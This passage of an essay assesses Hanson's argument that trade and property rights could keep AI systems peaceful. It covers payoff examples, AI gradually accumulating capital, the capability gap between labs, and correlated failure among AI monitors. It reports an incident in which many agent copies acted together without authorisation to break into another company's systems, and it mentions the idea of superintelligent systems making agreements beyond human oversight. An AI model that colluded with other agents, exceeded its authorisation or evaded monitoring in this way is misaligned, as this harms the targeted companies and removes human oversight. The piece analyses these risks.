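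Trade under enforceable contracts could make a surprise attack less attractive, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose enforceable contracts let them trade, and trade is worth 1 a year to each side for ten years if both keep the peace. Peace is then worth 13 to each side, compared with 4 for a surprise attack, so neither would gain by attacking first as long as it expected the other to keep the peace.

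The proposal depends on people having something that AI systems would buy. This is likely at first, when humans own the chips and power stations and can do physical jobs that machines can't. It becomes less likely as machines take over those jobs. People might still have land to rent out, but a system strong enough to take the land wouldn't need to pay for it.

Hanson noted in the agency post that AI systems allowed to save could eventually control most of the world's capital. If AI savers bought 5% of whatever humans still owned each year, humans would be left with about 8% after 50 years. That might be safe if the AI owners valued the courts as Hanson hopes ems would. It might also complete the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, without any AI breaking the law. AI systems' property rights could be limited, for example by letting them keep wages but not buy land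 or companies, although they would then gain less from peace.

### How close the rivals are

In 2022 Hanson wrote that machine learning systems were similar in ability and improving gradually, and that none seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Rival companies' models are still fairly close in ability. Artificial Analysis (September 2026) scored the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at 53 points each on a combined set of tests. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model had 58. Xiaomi said its best model, which anyone can download, scored about 46.

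A small gap in test scores could still matter if progress sped up. If ability doubles every four months, a leader three months ahead of its rival is about 1.7 times as capable. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would make it about 90 times as capable. Hanson could answer that rivals would also copy faster, so the lead would shrink. But that depends partly on how much the leader reveals, and companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves for a while before release.

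Hanson's remark about coups has held up less well. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of copies of OpenAI's agents had acted together without authorisation in July to break into another company's systems. All the agents came from one developer, so the incident doesn't show that rival systems would join forces, which Hanson finds implausible but Yudkowsky expects. A reader in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that superintelligent systems could make agreements that humans couldn't take part in, because humans can't reason reliably about the systems' code.

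The episode does show that counting AI systems is a poor way to count independent rivals. Suppose ten companies each use an AI to guard against the others' misconduct, and each AI has a 10% chance of going wrong. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but it could be as high as one in ten if they are copies of the same model and share the same flaw.
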